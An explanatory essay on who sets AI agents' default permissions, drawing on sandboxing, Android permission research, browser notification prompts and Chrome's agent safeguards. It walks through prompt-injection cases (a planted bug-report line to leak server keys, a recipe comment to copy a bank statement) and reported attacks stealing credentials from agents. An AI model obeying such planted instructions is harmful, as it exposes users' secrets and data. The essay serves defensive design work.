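# Who Sets the Default Permissions of AI Agents

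## What a default permission is and why it matters

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by running commands, calling tools and reading the results. Agents write software, fill in web forms, manage calendars and configure servers. These tasks require access to somebody's computer and accounts, and an agent product normally comes with rules about which files the agent may open, which servers it may contact, and when it must stop and ask a person. Those rules are its default permissions. They apply until somebody changes them, and for many agents, a company or open-source project writes them for people it will never meet.

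The deployer, the organisation or person who puts an agent to work, usually did not write the software. A hospital, a bank and a two-person web shop may all run the same coding agent with the same settings because those settings came with the download. All three then share the protections those settings provide and any mistakes in them.

### One task and the access it needs

A developer might give an agent a small job, such as fixing a web shop's order page that crashes for customers born on 29 February. The code is in a repository, a folder that holds the project's files and their history.

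The agent starts by reading files to find the function that handles dates. The job doesn't require any files outside the repository. But the same laptop holds the developer's tax return and the login keys for the shop's servers, and a program running under the developer's account can normally open those too.

Next the agent runs the project's tests to reproduce the crash. Permission to run commands is broader than it sounds, because a test command executes whatever code the repository contains, along with code in packages that strangers wrote. Then the agent edits the date function, which takes permission to write files. If the agent can write only inside the repository, the user can undo a bad edit from the project's history, but if it can write anywhere on the disk, some bad edits may be impossible to undo.

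Suppose a test now fails because a package is missing. The agent needs network access to download it, but an open connection also lets the agent send data out. Finally, to submit its fix to a code-hosting service, the agent needs a credential such as an access token. Depending on how the developer set up the token, it may also let the agent delete other people's work or open other private repositories.

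Besides the model's own mistakes, there is a danger that outsiders will manipulate the agent, because they write some of the text it reads, such as bug reports, package documentation and web pages. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text, such as a line in a bug report telling the agent to post the server keys to a certain address. This theft requires permission both to read the key file and to reach the address, so removing either permission prevents it. That is a good practical reason to grant the five kinds of access separately.

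Such rules should be applied after the model requests an action and before that action is carried out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, on which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model executes nothing. It produces text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a command and the file to run it on. The software around the model, called the harness, reads that request, carries it out and adds the output to a running list of messages, which goes back to the model for the next step. The paper calls this software the agent runtime and compares it to the kernel of an operating system, the core that controls which programs may access which resources.

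A rule in the model's written instructions is much weaker than a limit enforced by software. Many agents keep text files of guidance that include security advice, but Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies this advice, so text that arrives later can override it. Software that blocks access to the key file does so regardless of what the model has read.

### Defaults and mandatory limits

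The usual tool for such limits is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits the files, network and system functions a program can reach. For the bug fix, a sandbox might give the agent access to the repository but not the rest of the disk, and let it contact only the sites on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions with everything else refused. If the agent tries to go beyond these limits, the harness can refuse or show an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action. After approving forty harmless requests, a person will probably read the next one less carefully. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

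The default policy is the set of permissions that applies when nobody has chosen another. Even a product without a sandbox has a default policy, which lets the agent do anything the user's own account can do.

A mandatory limit is a restriction that a vendor or administrator sets and the people below them cannot loosen. It may be worded exactly like a default. Suppose a vendor ships its agent with network access turned off. If a developer can turn it on by editing a configuration file, the rule is a default. If the developer's employer installs a company-wide policy that keeps access off whatever the developer writes in that file, the rule is a mandatory limit for the developer, though it was a default for the employer. The vendor could also build the product so that the employer cannot turn access on either.

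The difference between a default and a mandatory limit matters for safety and for power. A default stays in place for people who have no strong view, but anyone else can change it. That includes a researcher who has a good reason to allow everything on a disposable test machine, and a developer who is in a hurry. Neither can override a mandatory limit. If the company that imposes the limit also sells its own agent, rivals will want to know whether the limit applies to that agent too.

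### The layers and who ships their defaults

An agent runs on several levels of technology at once, and more than one of them can carry permission rules.

| Layer | What its rules cover | Who ships the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and runtime | The enclosed environment in which an agent's processes run | NVIDIA, a chip maker, with its OpenShell software |
| Operating system | Files, devices, programs and connections on a computer or phone | Microsoft (Windows), Apple (macOS and iOS), Google (Android) |
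| Browser | What sites, extensions and browsing agents may do with pages and signed-in accounts | Google (Chrome), Apple (Safari), Microsoft (Edge), Mozilla (Firefox) |
| Harness | Which commands run at once, which need approval, which never run | OpenAI (Codex), Anthropic (Claude Code), maintainers of open-source agents such as OpenClaw |
| Tool protocol | How an agent connects to outside tools and data | Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and of software that uses it |

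An action goes through only if every layer that checks it allows it. On a Windows laptop, for example, the harness may approve a command and Windows may still refuse access to the file. A strict rule in one layer can therefore make up for a loose one in another, which matters most when the harness's own check is weak. Pirch and colleagues found that in all four agents they examined, the code controlling file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes input. An attacker who gains control of the input-processing code therefore has a good chance of getting past the file access controls, unless a layer beneath the harness also blocks the action.

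One layer can only partly compensate for another because each has different information. A connection to a code-hosting site looks much the same to the operating system whether the agent is submitting a fix or publishing the customer list. The harness has access to the actual command, and the hosting service can check what the token permits.

### How concentrated each layer is

If a few vendors controlled every layer, their defaults would be nearly universal. Some of the figures are evidence for that degree of control, and others are evidence against it.

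Android has about 73% of the phone market and iOS about 22%, so Google and Apple set the default permissions for nearly every phone, though phone makers can adjust Android's.

Browser use is also concentrated. Chrome leads in every count, with Safari second. StatCounter, a firm that measures web traffic, put Chrome at 65.6% of browsing in September 2026. Cloudflare's figure for July was 68%, while Wikimedia's for the same month was only 53.9%. These sources measure different sites and count in different ways, and the 14-point gap between the July figures is a reason to treat all such numbers with caution. Edge has between 4% and 7%, but on Windows it uses Blink, the same engine as Chrome. A flaw in Blink can therefore affect more people than Chrome's share implies, although Microsoft decides Edge's permissions.

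Windows has a smaller majority on desktop computers than it used to. In June 2026, StatCounter put Windows at 56.55% and Linux at 4.39%, according to Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026). Apple's systems, which StatCounter lists under two labels, total 16.4% in the fuller list in InternetUA's *Windows вперше за багато років опустилася нижче 60% ринку ПК* (2026). Even with ChromeOS, the systems on that list total less than 79%, leaving over a fifth of the traffic unaccounted for. StatCounter also counts page views rather than machines, and its figures can change abruptly. Linux's share in North America suddenly passed 10% in the summer of 2026, and TechSpot's *Linux just cracked 10% desktop usage in North America* (2026) offers no firm explanation. None of these desktop figures cover the servers where many agents run, often on Linux.

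Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing capacity, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the same group. Google held the most, which Epoch AI attributes to TPUs, the chips Google designs itself.

Nvidia's share of AI chips is a poor measure of its share of default policies. AI chips run the model, but the commands in the bug fix, such as the test run and the download, typically run on an ordinary processor in a laptop or a rented server, so the sandbox has to be there too. A company can run its models on Nvidia hardware for years without installing Nvidia's sandbox. The chip business does give Nvidia a valuable way to reach customers.

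*Sandboxing and AI*, by the security engineer akingscote (2026), lists about a dozen products and services for enclosing agents, including Microsoft Execution Containers, Docker Sandbox, E2B, Daytona, Cloudflare's sandbox and OpenShell, and warns that the list is incomplete. akingscote thinks a ready-made sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a laptop, but recommends building one's own to test a model's hacking abilities. This means that some of the most demanding users don't inherit default permissions from a sandbox vendor. Even with this many products available, one of them could have most of the customers.

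Market share is harder to measure for coding agents because they run in terminals and code editors, which web-traffic counters don't cover. Popularity figures often measure something other than use. Pirch and colleagues note that OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in May 2026, making it the site's sixth most-starred project. But a star is more like a bookmark, and it doesn't show whether the person ever ran the program or with which settings. Measuring the market share of Codex or Claude Code would require counting the agents in use, and measuring how widely their defaults are used would require counting configurations as well.

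### Why people keep defaults

A vendor's market share matters more when deployers keep its default settings, and research on other kinds of choice suggests that many will. The best single source of evidence is *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. It covers 58 datasets with 73,675 participants in total. Each dataset compared an opt-out condition, where the option is already selected and people must act to decline it, with an opt-in condition, where they must act to get it.

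On average, the opt-out condition raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The researchers also tested for publication bias and estimated that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they urge caution about that test.

The results behind this average varied widely. Of the 58, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two showed the default reducing uptake. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the 27-point average can't be applied to a new setting with confidence. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes later research in which default effects were smaller and less consistent.

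That paper also recounts an organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, and 42% did when not donating was the default. Among participants who had no default and had to choose, 79% chose to donate. So nearly all of the gap came from the non-donation default lowering the rate. If agent deployers behaved the same way, a harness that made them pick a policy during installation might lead almost as many of them to use the strict policy as one that shipped with it switched on. But they may well behave differently, because a network policy takes much longer to understand than a donor form.

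Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why defaults hold. People may take the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice (endorsement). They may feel that they already have the default option and would lose something by switching (endowment). Or they may keep it to save the effort of changing it (ease). Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design drew on each explanation. Defaults had larger effects in studies that drew more on endorsement or endowment. The same was not true of ease, which surprised the researchers, but they plausibly suggest this is because few of the studies varied the effort of switching by much. Governments do vary it. For example, Chile at one point required people who wanted to refuse organ donation to provide a notarised statement instead of ticking a box.

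All three seem likely to apply to agent permissions. The vendor knows the product better than the deployer does, so its settings look like advice. Effort may matter more than it did in the pooled studies, since Pirch and colleagues found that running the agents they tested securely took detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. A deployer without that knowledge will find it hard to tighten a loose default.

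Unlike a pension default, which runs in the background, a strict agent policy interrupts work by blocking a download or asking for approval in the middle of a job. Each interruption gives deployers a reason to switch it off. Loose defaults cause no such friction until something goes wrong, so deployers may well keep them more often than strict ones.

The meta-analysis's search for studies ended in May 2017, before agents of this kind existed, and none of its 58 datasets measures how many agent deployers keep the shipped settings. That number has to come from data on agents in use, and it may well differ between products.

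### What one default does across many deployments

Some arithmetic shows why small changes to a default can matter, and which quantities the answer depends on. The inputs here are invented for illustration. Let N be the number of deployments, m the share that use one vendor's product, r the share of those that keep the default, and d the amount by which a safer default lowers the chance of a harmful incident in a year. The number of incidents avoided is then

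N × m × r × d.

If a vendor supplies 60% of 100,000 deployments and 80% of its users keep the default, a new default that lowers the yearly incident rate by half a percentage point would prevent 100,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.005 = 240 incidents a year. No single deployer would notice so small a reduction, but the vendor can prevent all 240 incidents by changing one file.

The formula overstates the vendor's effect because it also counts deployers who would have chosen the safer setting anyway. Suppose 80% have the setting when it is on by default, and 53% would have switched it on themselves. The difference is 27 percentage points, the average from the meta-analysis. Only that 27% are protected because of the default, so the total falls to 100,000 × 0.6 × 0.27 × 0.005 = 81.

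A vendor also has to consider r when raising d. A stricter policy might cut the chance of an incident by one percentage point, twice as much as before, but irritate users so much that only 30% keep it. By the original formula, it would avoid 100,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 180 incidents, fewer than the milder policy's 240. A mandatory limit removes this trade-off by fixing r at 1, at least among customers who stay.

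A widely used default also spreads its flaws, such as a gap in the sandbox that lets an agent read files the sandbox is supposed to hide. Suppose any vendor's default has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw. If one vendor serves all 100,000 deployments and everyone keeps its settings, there is a 2% chance that all 100,000 are exposed together. If ten vendors with independent flaws each serve a tenth of the deployments, the chance that at least one vendor has a flaw rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but usually only one vendor's 10,000 deployments will be exposed. The chance that two or more vendors are flawed, exposing at least 20,000 deployments, is about 1.6%. The chance that all ten are flawed is 0.02¹⁰, or roughly one in a hundred million billion.

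The expected number of exposed deployments is 2,000 in both cases, so anyone who cares only about the average should be indifferent between one vendor and ten. The case for ten depends on harm growing faster than the number of deployments exposed, which seems right for many failures. A flaw that opens every deployment is worth far more to an attacker than one that opens a tenth of them, and when one hospital's systems go down, it helps if the hospital across town uses a different vendor.

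There are two good replies. The first is that a single vendor can fix every deployment with one update and can afford more testing than ten small rivals. If that testing cut its chance of a flaw to 1%, the expected number of exposed deployments would halve to 1,000, and a deployer might reasonably accept the small risk of a total failure in exchange. The second is that the ten vendors may not be independent. Sandbox products can share components such as gVisor or Firecracker, both of which akingscote describes among the core technologies of the trade. If all ten vendors build on the same flawed component, all 100,000 deployments are exposed at once, just as with a single vendor.

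## Android: from permissions at installation to permissions at use

Google has set default permissions for other people's software on Android for well over a decade. On early versions, people had to accept every permission an app requested before they could install it. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to request sensitive access while they run. Researchers studied what people did under both models, so there is good evidence on how well each one worked.

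### All or nothing at installation

An Android developer lists the permissions an app needs in the app's manifest file. Under the first model, a person who pressed "Download" in Google's store saw this list on a final page and could either accept all of it or cancel, so nobody could install a game but deny it access to the address book. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, ranging from using the camera to keeping the screen awake, and users saw an app's list only when they installed it.

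Asking users to approve permissions at installation gave them a lot of responsibility, because Google didn't review or restrict apps at the time, according to *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012). Google showed the list of permissions only once to avoid approval fatigue.

Felt and colleagues tested whether people used the list. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. In October they met 25 more at a coffee shop and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers hid their interest in security so that participants wouldn't be more careful than usual.

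In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, four (about 17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the page listed them. The in-person sample is small, but the researchers recruited participants for the two studies in different ways and still got nearly the same figure.

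Few people understood the permissions either. The survey asked each person what three randomly chosen permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 people (2.6%) got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, though 53% of answers had at least one correct choice. The researchers also asked the 25 participants a simpler question, whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which was no better than guessing.

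The wording was part of the problem. Permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls. The list also showed only what an app could do. To work out that an app couldn't send texts, a person had to know that Android had a separate texting permission and notice that it was missing.

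The list did help a minority. Five of the 25 could describe rejecting an app over its permissions, and Felt and colleagues hoped that such people would warn others in reviews. The researchers advised against letting users grant permissions one at a time until people understood permissions better, because it would complicate the screen without giving users more real control. Three years later, Google let users decide on sensitive permissions separately.

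### What apps did with their permissions

The harm from accepting a list of permissions without reading it depends on how apps use the access. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android to record every time an app used a resource protected by a permission. Thirty-six people used the modified phones as their main phones for a week.

The phones recorded 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. For 75% of them, the person had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. Many requests were harmless, such as checks for an internet connection, so the researchers looked separately at 12 sensitive permissions, including those for location, text messages and browser history. Apps made 11,598 requests per person per day under these permissions, and 5,111 of them, or about 213 an hour, exposed data.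 Android displayed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but apps usually got the location in other ways, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots taken when an app had used one of the 12 permissions. They said they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data for what it was doing. The 35% figure is probably a poor estimate of how much people would block in practice. The researchers chose the requests to cover many different apps and permissions, and participants could say they would have blocked a request without consequence, whereas a real refusal might stop the app working.

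Still, these people wanted to refuse far more than the old model allowed, and nobody could answer 213 prompts an hour. One compromise is to ask only the first time an app requests a permission. Wijesekera and colleagues objected that a person may approve the first request at a sensible moment, such as when a map is open, and that the approval then covers later uses the person never sees.

### Android 6.0 and the apps that kept the old rules

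Google chose this compromise for Android 6.0. According to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), Android now has three broad classes of permission: install-time, runtime and special. Install-time permissions include "normal" ones, such as changing the wallpaper, which Android grants without a prompt to every app that lists them. Runtime permissions are those Google labels "dangerous" because they expose private data or give control over the device, and an app has to ask for them while it is running. Special permissions cover a few powerful functions, such as drawing over other apps, and people generally have to turn them on in the settings.

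Google presented the change to developers as a convenience. Lake (2015) pointed out in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* that people could start using an app without first reading a list of permissions, and that users no longer had to accept a new permission before an app could update. Developers could choose when to ask and explain why, but they had to write apps that still worked when the user refused permission or later withdrew it.

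Older apps weren't built to handle a refusal, so Google let them keep the old rules. Each app declares a target version, the version of Android its developer wrote it for. As Samsung Knox's *Android M permissions* explains, an app that targeted a version below 6.0 used the old model even on a phone running 6.0. According to a copy of Google's documentation kept by the e Foundation, users could still revoke these apps' permissions. They had to do so in the settings, and until then the app had every permission it had requested.

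This meant that a developer could avoid the new prompts by declaring an old target version. Cunningham (2019), writing for Google, reported that over 95% of the spyware the company detected outside its own store did this. This reflects badly on the exemption, but it also suggests that the prompts worked to some extent, since spyware authors would have had little reason to avoid them if everyone pressed "Allow".

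Google then used its store, Google Play, to move developers to the new model. *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come* (Cunningham, 2017) announced in December 2017 that new apps would have to target Android 8.0 or higher from August 2018, and updates to existing apps from November 2018. The minimum would then rise every year. A developer who ignored the rule could no longer send bug fixes to users through the store.

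More than 150,000 apps added support for runtime permissions during 2018, according to Cunningham. Some would have done so without the rule, but Google did not estimate how many. Huawei, Xiaomi, Tencent and four other companies with major app stores in China planned to require the same minimum target version in 2019. Google's malware scanner also began warning people who tried to install apps with old target versions from any source.

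At first, the rule didn't apply to apps whose developers had stopped updating them. Google later extended it in *Upcoming new policies* by hiding apps that targeted old versions of Android from new users on the latest versions. Since 31 August 2026, new apps and updates have generally had to target Android 16, according to Android Developers, Google's documentation site. Existing apps must target Android 15 to remain available to new users with more recent phones, though developers could ask for an extension to 1 November.

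Google therefore did not require new apps in its store to use runtime permissions until three years after it launched them. In the meantime, the safer default protected people only in apps whose developers had chosen to adopt it.

### Temporary permissions and how often people refuse

Later versions of Android made permissions narrower and shorter-lived. Android 10 let people allow an app to access their location only while they were using it. Android 11 added one-time permission for location, the microphone and the camera. It also began to reset an app's sensitive permissions if the user hadn't opened it for a few months, so approvals for forgotten apps now expire unless the user acts to keep them. Previously, those approvals stayed in place if the user did nothing.

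*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of how people respond to the prompts. It followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each, using an app that recorded their decisions on their own phones. They made 36,152 decisions and refused 16.7% of the time, close to the 16% that an earlier American study had found. The refusal rate was 30% for the microphone, 15% for location and 12% for storage. It was 25% in Argentina and 12% in the United States, although Google ships the same prompt to both.

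The sample may understate how often people refuse. Every participant had agreed to let researchers monitor their phone for a month in return for $10, and people who guard their privacy closely are less likely to accept such an offer.

People refused 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected, compared with 12.2% of the ones they had expected. This is some evidence that they were thinking about their answers. It also supports asking at the moment of use, when a person can see what the app is doing.

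Cao and colleagues also found that people refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation from the app, compared with 15.4% of requests without one. I am wary of this result.

 

Many apps first show the explanation in their own dialog. A person who presses "Not now" there never reaches Android's prompt, so the study's refusal rate excludes that refusal. The researchers identified 540 such refusals, compared with 1,804 explained requests that reached the prompt. Counting these refusals would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to roughly 28%, higher than the rate for unexplained ones.

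After 24% of approvals, people said they would have preferred to give permission temporarily. But they rarely went back to withdraw it. People made only 8% of all decisions in the settings menu, and most of those granted a permission. This is a good case for permissions that expire automatically.

### Who could refuse what

In *The Android Platform Security Model* (2019), Google engineers Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues describe Android as a system of shared consent, in which an action should go ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree. Google has far more power than users or developers, however, because it decides which permissions count as dangerous and how the other parties consent.

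Android 6.0, released in 2015, reduced phone makers' control over permissions. Before then, they and mobile carriers could preinstall apps with permissions already granted and not tell the buyer. Since then, they have needed an exception to grant permissions in advance, according to the Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's code and documentation. The default dialling app can have one, for example. Phone makers can change the colours of the permission prompt but not its position or the rules for when it appears. The project's *9.1. Permissions* also requires them to enforce every standard permission without altering any, though they may add their own.

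Android's code is open source, so a manufacturer can ignore these requirements and build a device without asking Google. But Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that it then can't advertise the device as Android or ship it with Google's services. Most phone makers would lose a lot by giving these up just to change a permission prompt.

Users can now refuse one permission and keep the app, but they still face mandatory limits. Since Android 10, an app can get certain permissions, such as access to text messages and call logs, only if it is on an allowlist. The store that installs the app can add it to the list, but the user can't. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018) describes another limit, a lower-level security policy that applies whatever users choose in the prompts. On a phone that an employer manages, the employer's policy can also block actions.

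Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, so it has fewer parties to deal with. iOS was already asking for access to data such as location and contacts on first use when Google adopted the same approach. Apple can also add a new prompt for every iPhone app on its own, as it later did for tracking, which drew scrutiny from competition authorities.

### How much of this applies to agents

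Pirch and colleagues propose a similar permission system for agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with tools, for doing a particular job. Each skill would declare the permissions it needs, the user would approve them, and the harness would check every tool call against them. A weather skill, for instance, would have no access to email.

This is one of several operating system techniques that they consider for agents, and some carry over better than others.

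| Technique | Version for agents | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Declared permissions | Each skill lists what it needs, and the harness enforces the list | Well for setting outer limits, less well for judging individual actions |
| Sandboxing | Tools run with a restricted view of files, network and passwords | Well, if every route to the outside is covered |
| Network filtering | An allowlist of sites, plus limits on which accounts the agent may message | Well for sites, but messages need additional rules |
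| Process isolation | Each tool call gets only the data it needs | Needs a new design, because tools now share the model's context |
| Separating data from code | The model treats a web page as information and never as instructions | No reliable equivalent yet |

Their tests support the distinction between sandboxing and isolation. They tried five attacks on the host system, such as stealing credentials, against each of four agents. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. The other three agents, which ran with some form of sandboxing, together blocked 13 of the 15 attempts. None of the four properly isolated each user's data, so an attacker could extract another user's conversations on all of them.

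Declared permissions are less informative for an agent than for an app. A developer writes an app's code before anyone installs it, so the manifest describes an existing program that others can inspect. A skill is mostly text, and the model chooses which tools to call as it works. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. The agent in the web shop example needs permission to run commands. A manifest would list this as a single entry, and the user would learn little from it about what the agent will do.

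Combinations of permissions are even harder to judge. Suppose the shop's owner lets the agent read the order database to find the customers affected by the crash, and also lets it post comments on the public bug report. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but an instruction planted in the bug report could get the agent to paste customers' addresses into a comment without exceeding its permissions.

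Apps can also combine permissions harmfully. An app with access to contacts and the internet can upload the whole address book, and Android has no prompt for that combination. But somebody has to write that behaviour into the app, where a store or researcher may find it. With an agent, a stranger can cause a new combination by writing a sentence that the agent happens to read. A rule that tracks where data came from would help, for example by stopping the agent from posting public comments once it has read customer records. Pirch and colleagues recommend labelling data by its source and checking actions outside the model, which goes well beyond a phone's permission prompt.

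Agent developers have already borrowed permission prompts from phones. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Some proposals offer phone-style choices such as "Always", "Once" and "Never", and four of the five commercial agents relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The Android studies give reason to doubt that prompts will be enough. Phone users refused surprising requests more often, but they had some idea of what a weather app should need. It is much harder to know what to expect from a long shell command, especially for people who use an agent to avoid working out the commands themselves.

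Temporary permissions seem a better fit. An agent's job usually has a clear end, so its access to the order database could expire when the bug is fixed. This wouldn't prevent a harmful combination during the job, but it would stop old approvals from accumulating and being exploited through a later planted instruction.

Any such system would also face Android's problem with older apps. Skill marketplaces offered more than a million skills when Pirch and colleagues wrote, and the system would have to give a skill that declares no permissions either a default set or none. If it grants broad access to keep those skills working, malicious authors can leave out the declaration, much as spyware authors declared an old version of Android. Google could eventually stop this because most developers needed its store. Skills can come from many marketplaces or a plain folder of files, so the harness itself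 would have to refuse undeclared access, and its maintainers would have to accept that many existing skills would stop working.

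## Browsers: site permissions and agents that browse

Browsers run code from far more unfamiliar sources than phones do. A person might install a few dozen apps in a year but open pages from hundreds of websites, and a single page can include scripts from advertisers and other companies the person has never heard of. Nobody could approve all this code before it ran, so browser makers use two kinds of protection, isolation and site permissions, and ask the user only about site permissions.

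### Isolation and permissions

Browsers isolate websites from one another and from the rest of the computer. The central rule is the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading another origin's data. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, so in practice a bank and a gossip site always have different origins. If a person is signed in to the bank in one tab and opens the gossip site in another, the gossip site's scripts can't read the bank balance.

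Browser makers back up this rule by splitting the browser into separate processes. Chrome runs web page code in sandboxed processes with very little access to files and devices, and its Site Isolation feature puts different sites in different processes. An attacker who exploits a bug in the code that displays pages still has to break out of the process to reach another site's data.

Browsers have no prompt or ordinary setting that lets users allow the gossip site to read the bank's pages, so isolation is a mandatory limit for users. The bank, but not the gossip site, can make exceptions for the bank's data by having its server name other sites whose scripts may read its responses.

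Browsers ask the user whether a site may use the camera or location or send notifications, and they remember the answer for each site. A fixed rule doesn't work for these permissions because a video-call site needs the camera, a gossip site doesn't, and the browser can't reliably tell them apart.

### Notifications and the trouble with asking

Notifications let a site show messages on a user's screen even when the site isn't open. Chrome has supported them since 2015. By default, a site could send nothing until the user agreed. But any site could ask at any time, and many asked as soon as the page loaded.

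Mozilla reported in 2019 that the test version of Firefox had shown about 18 million notification prompts in one month, and that people accepted fewer than 3% of them. Almost 19% of the prompts led people to leave the site immediately. The same users accepted about 85% of requests for the camera or microphone, so they weren't refusing every request out of habit.

Later that year Mozilla released figures for the ordinary version of Firefox. Google's engineers then analysed more than 800 million prompts shown to over 300 million Chrome users in ten days of March 2020. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues reported the study in *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*.

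| Browser and period | Notification prompts accepted |
|---|---|
| Firefox Beta, December 2018 to January 2019 | Under 3% |
| Firefox 63, one month | 1.6% (23.66 million of 1.45 billion) |
| Firefox release study, 2019 | About 1% |
| Chrome on desktop, March 2020 | 10% |
| Chrome on Android, March 2020 | 21% |

The gap between Firefox and Chrome probably has little to do with their users. Firefox had let sites ask again every time someone opened them in a new tab, so one uninterested person could account for many of the unaccepted prompts. The two Chrome figures aren't quite comparable either, because people on a desktop can ignore the prompt and keep reading, while people on Android have to answer it first. But even in the best case, people turned down or ignored about four prompts in five.

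Notification requests also made up 74% of the permission prompts that Chrome users saw. This is likely to cause approval fatigue, because people got most of their practice answering prompts from requests they didn't want, and a request for the camera looked much the same.

Mozilla tried making sites wait until the user had clicked, tapped or pressed a key before asking for permission. In the release study, existing users accepted 24% of first-time prompts that followed such an action, and new users accepted 56%. Some of this improvement must come from the sites themselves, since a site that already waited for a click was probably offering something people wanted. But when Mozilla enforced the rule in Nightly, the most experimental version of Firefox, people accepted 52% of first-time prompts.

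As a result, Mozilla replaced the "Not Now" button with "Never" in Firefox 70, and in Firefox 72 it began requiring some user action before a site could show the prompt. If a site requests permission before then, Firefox shows only a small icon in the address bar, which the user can click to allow notifications.

Chromium Blog's *Introducing quieter permission UI for notifications* (2020) criticized the many sites that requested notification permission on a person's first visit, and announced a quieter prompt for Chrome 80, a crossed-out bell in the address bar. Chrome showed it to people who tended to block notifications and on sites whose requests people rarely accepted. In a test on more than 40 million users, Bilogrevic and colleagues found that the quieter prompt cut unnecessary actions, such as clicking to dismiss a prompt, by up to 30%, while the acceptance rate fell by less than 5%.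 Clicks are an imperfect measure of what people want, but the result suggests that most of the interruptions it removed had not been useful to anyone.

Quieter prompts can't help people who have already allowed notifications from an abusive site. Chromium Blog's *Protecting Chrome users from abusive notifications* (2020) describes sites that required people to allow notifications before seeing the content, and notifications that spread malware or tricked people into giving up private information. Google later made Chrome automatically withdraw notification permission from sites people had stopped engaging with, much as Android withdraws permissions from unused apps.

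### What the standard leaves to browser makers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, publishes the specification for notifications, which requires a site to have permission before displaying one. If nobody has decided, the browser must treat that as a refusal. Permission can also come from the "user agent on behalf of the user", meaning the browser. Browser makers largely decide when the prompt appears, how large it is and when a permission expires.

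Browser makers used this freedom differently. Mozilla applied one rule to every site, Google targeted particular users and sites, and Safari's prompt changed separately. Microsoft adopted the quiet prompt Google had designed but turned it on by default for all Edge users on all sites, which made Edge's default stricter than Chrome's.

A small browser can therefore try a stricter rule without waiting for anyone, but websites have much more reason to adapt to Chrome, which accounts for well over half of browsing. Google publishes the share of people who accept and block each site's requests, and its *Notification permission data in CrUX* warns developers that Chrome automatically moves sites with very low acceptance rates to the quieter prompt. A publisher that wants to keep the full prompt has to persuade enough Chrome users to say yes, even though the W3C never voted on that requirement.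 Google's control over Chrome's defaults became far more contentious with third-party cookies, and competition authorities got involved.

### Chrome's safeguards for its agent

An agent in the browser can undo much of the protection that comes from isolating websites from each other. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a recipe and put the ingredients in a supermarket basket. An attacker has left a comment under the recipe telling agents to open the user's email and copy the latest bank statement. The same-origin policy would stop a script on the recipe page from reading the email, but the agent can open the email site in the user's browser, where the user is already signed in, and read the message.

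Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, acknowledged this problem and set out Google's response. The design gives the agent two lists of origins for each task. The agent may only read from origins on the first list, but it may also click and type on origins on the second. The recipe site would be on the first list, the supermarket on the second, and the email site on neither.

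The planning model can propose a new site, but a separate check decides whether the site is relevant. That check doesn't see web content, so the attacker can't give it instructions through the comment. Chrome also hides from the planning model parts of a page that come from unrelated origins, such as advertisements. Because an agent could leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it opens, Chrome limits model-written addresses to known, public ones.

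A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then approves or rejects each proposed action according to whether it serves the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, which makes it harder to manipulate. Manipulation may still be possible, because the planning model that proposes the actions may have read the attacker's comment. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

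Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm certain steps:

- Before the agent opens a sensitive site, such as a bank or a site with medical information, Chrome checks the address against a fixed list and asks.
- Before it signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager, Chrome asks, and the model never gets direct access to the password.
- Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or leave the step to the user.

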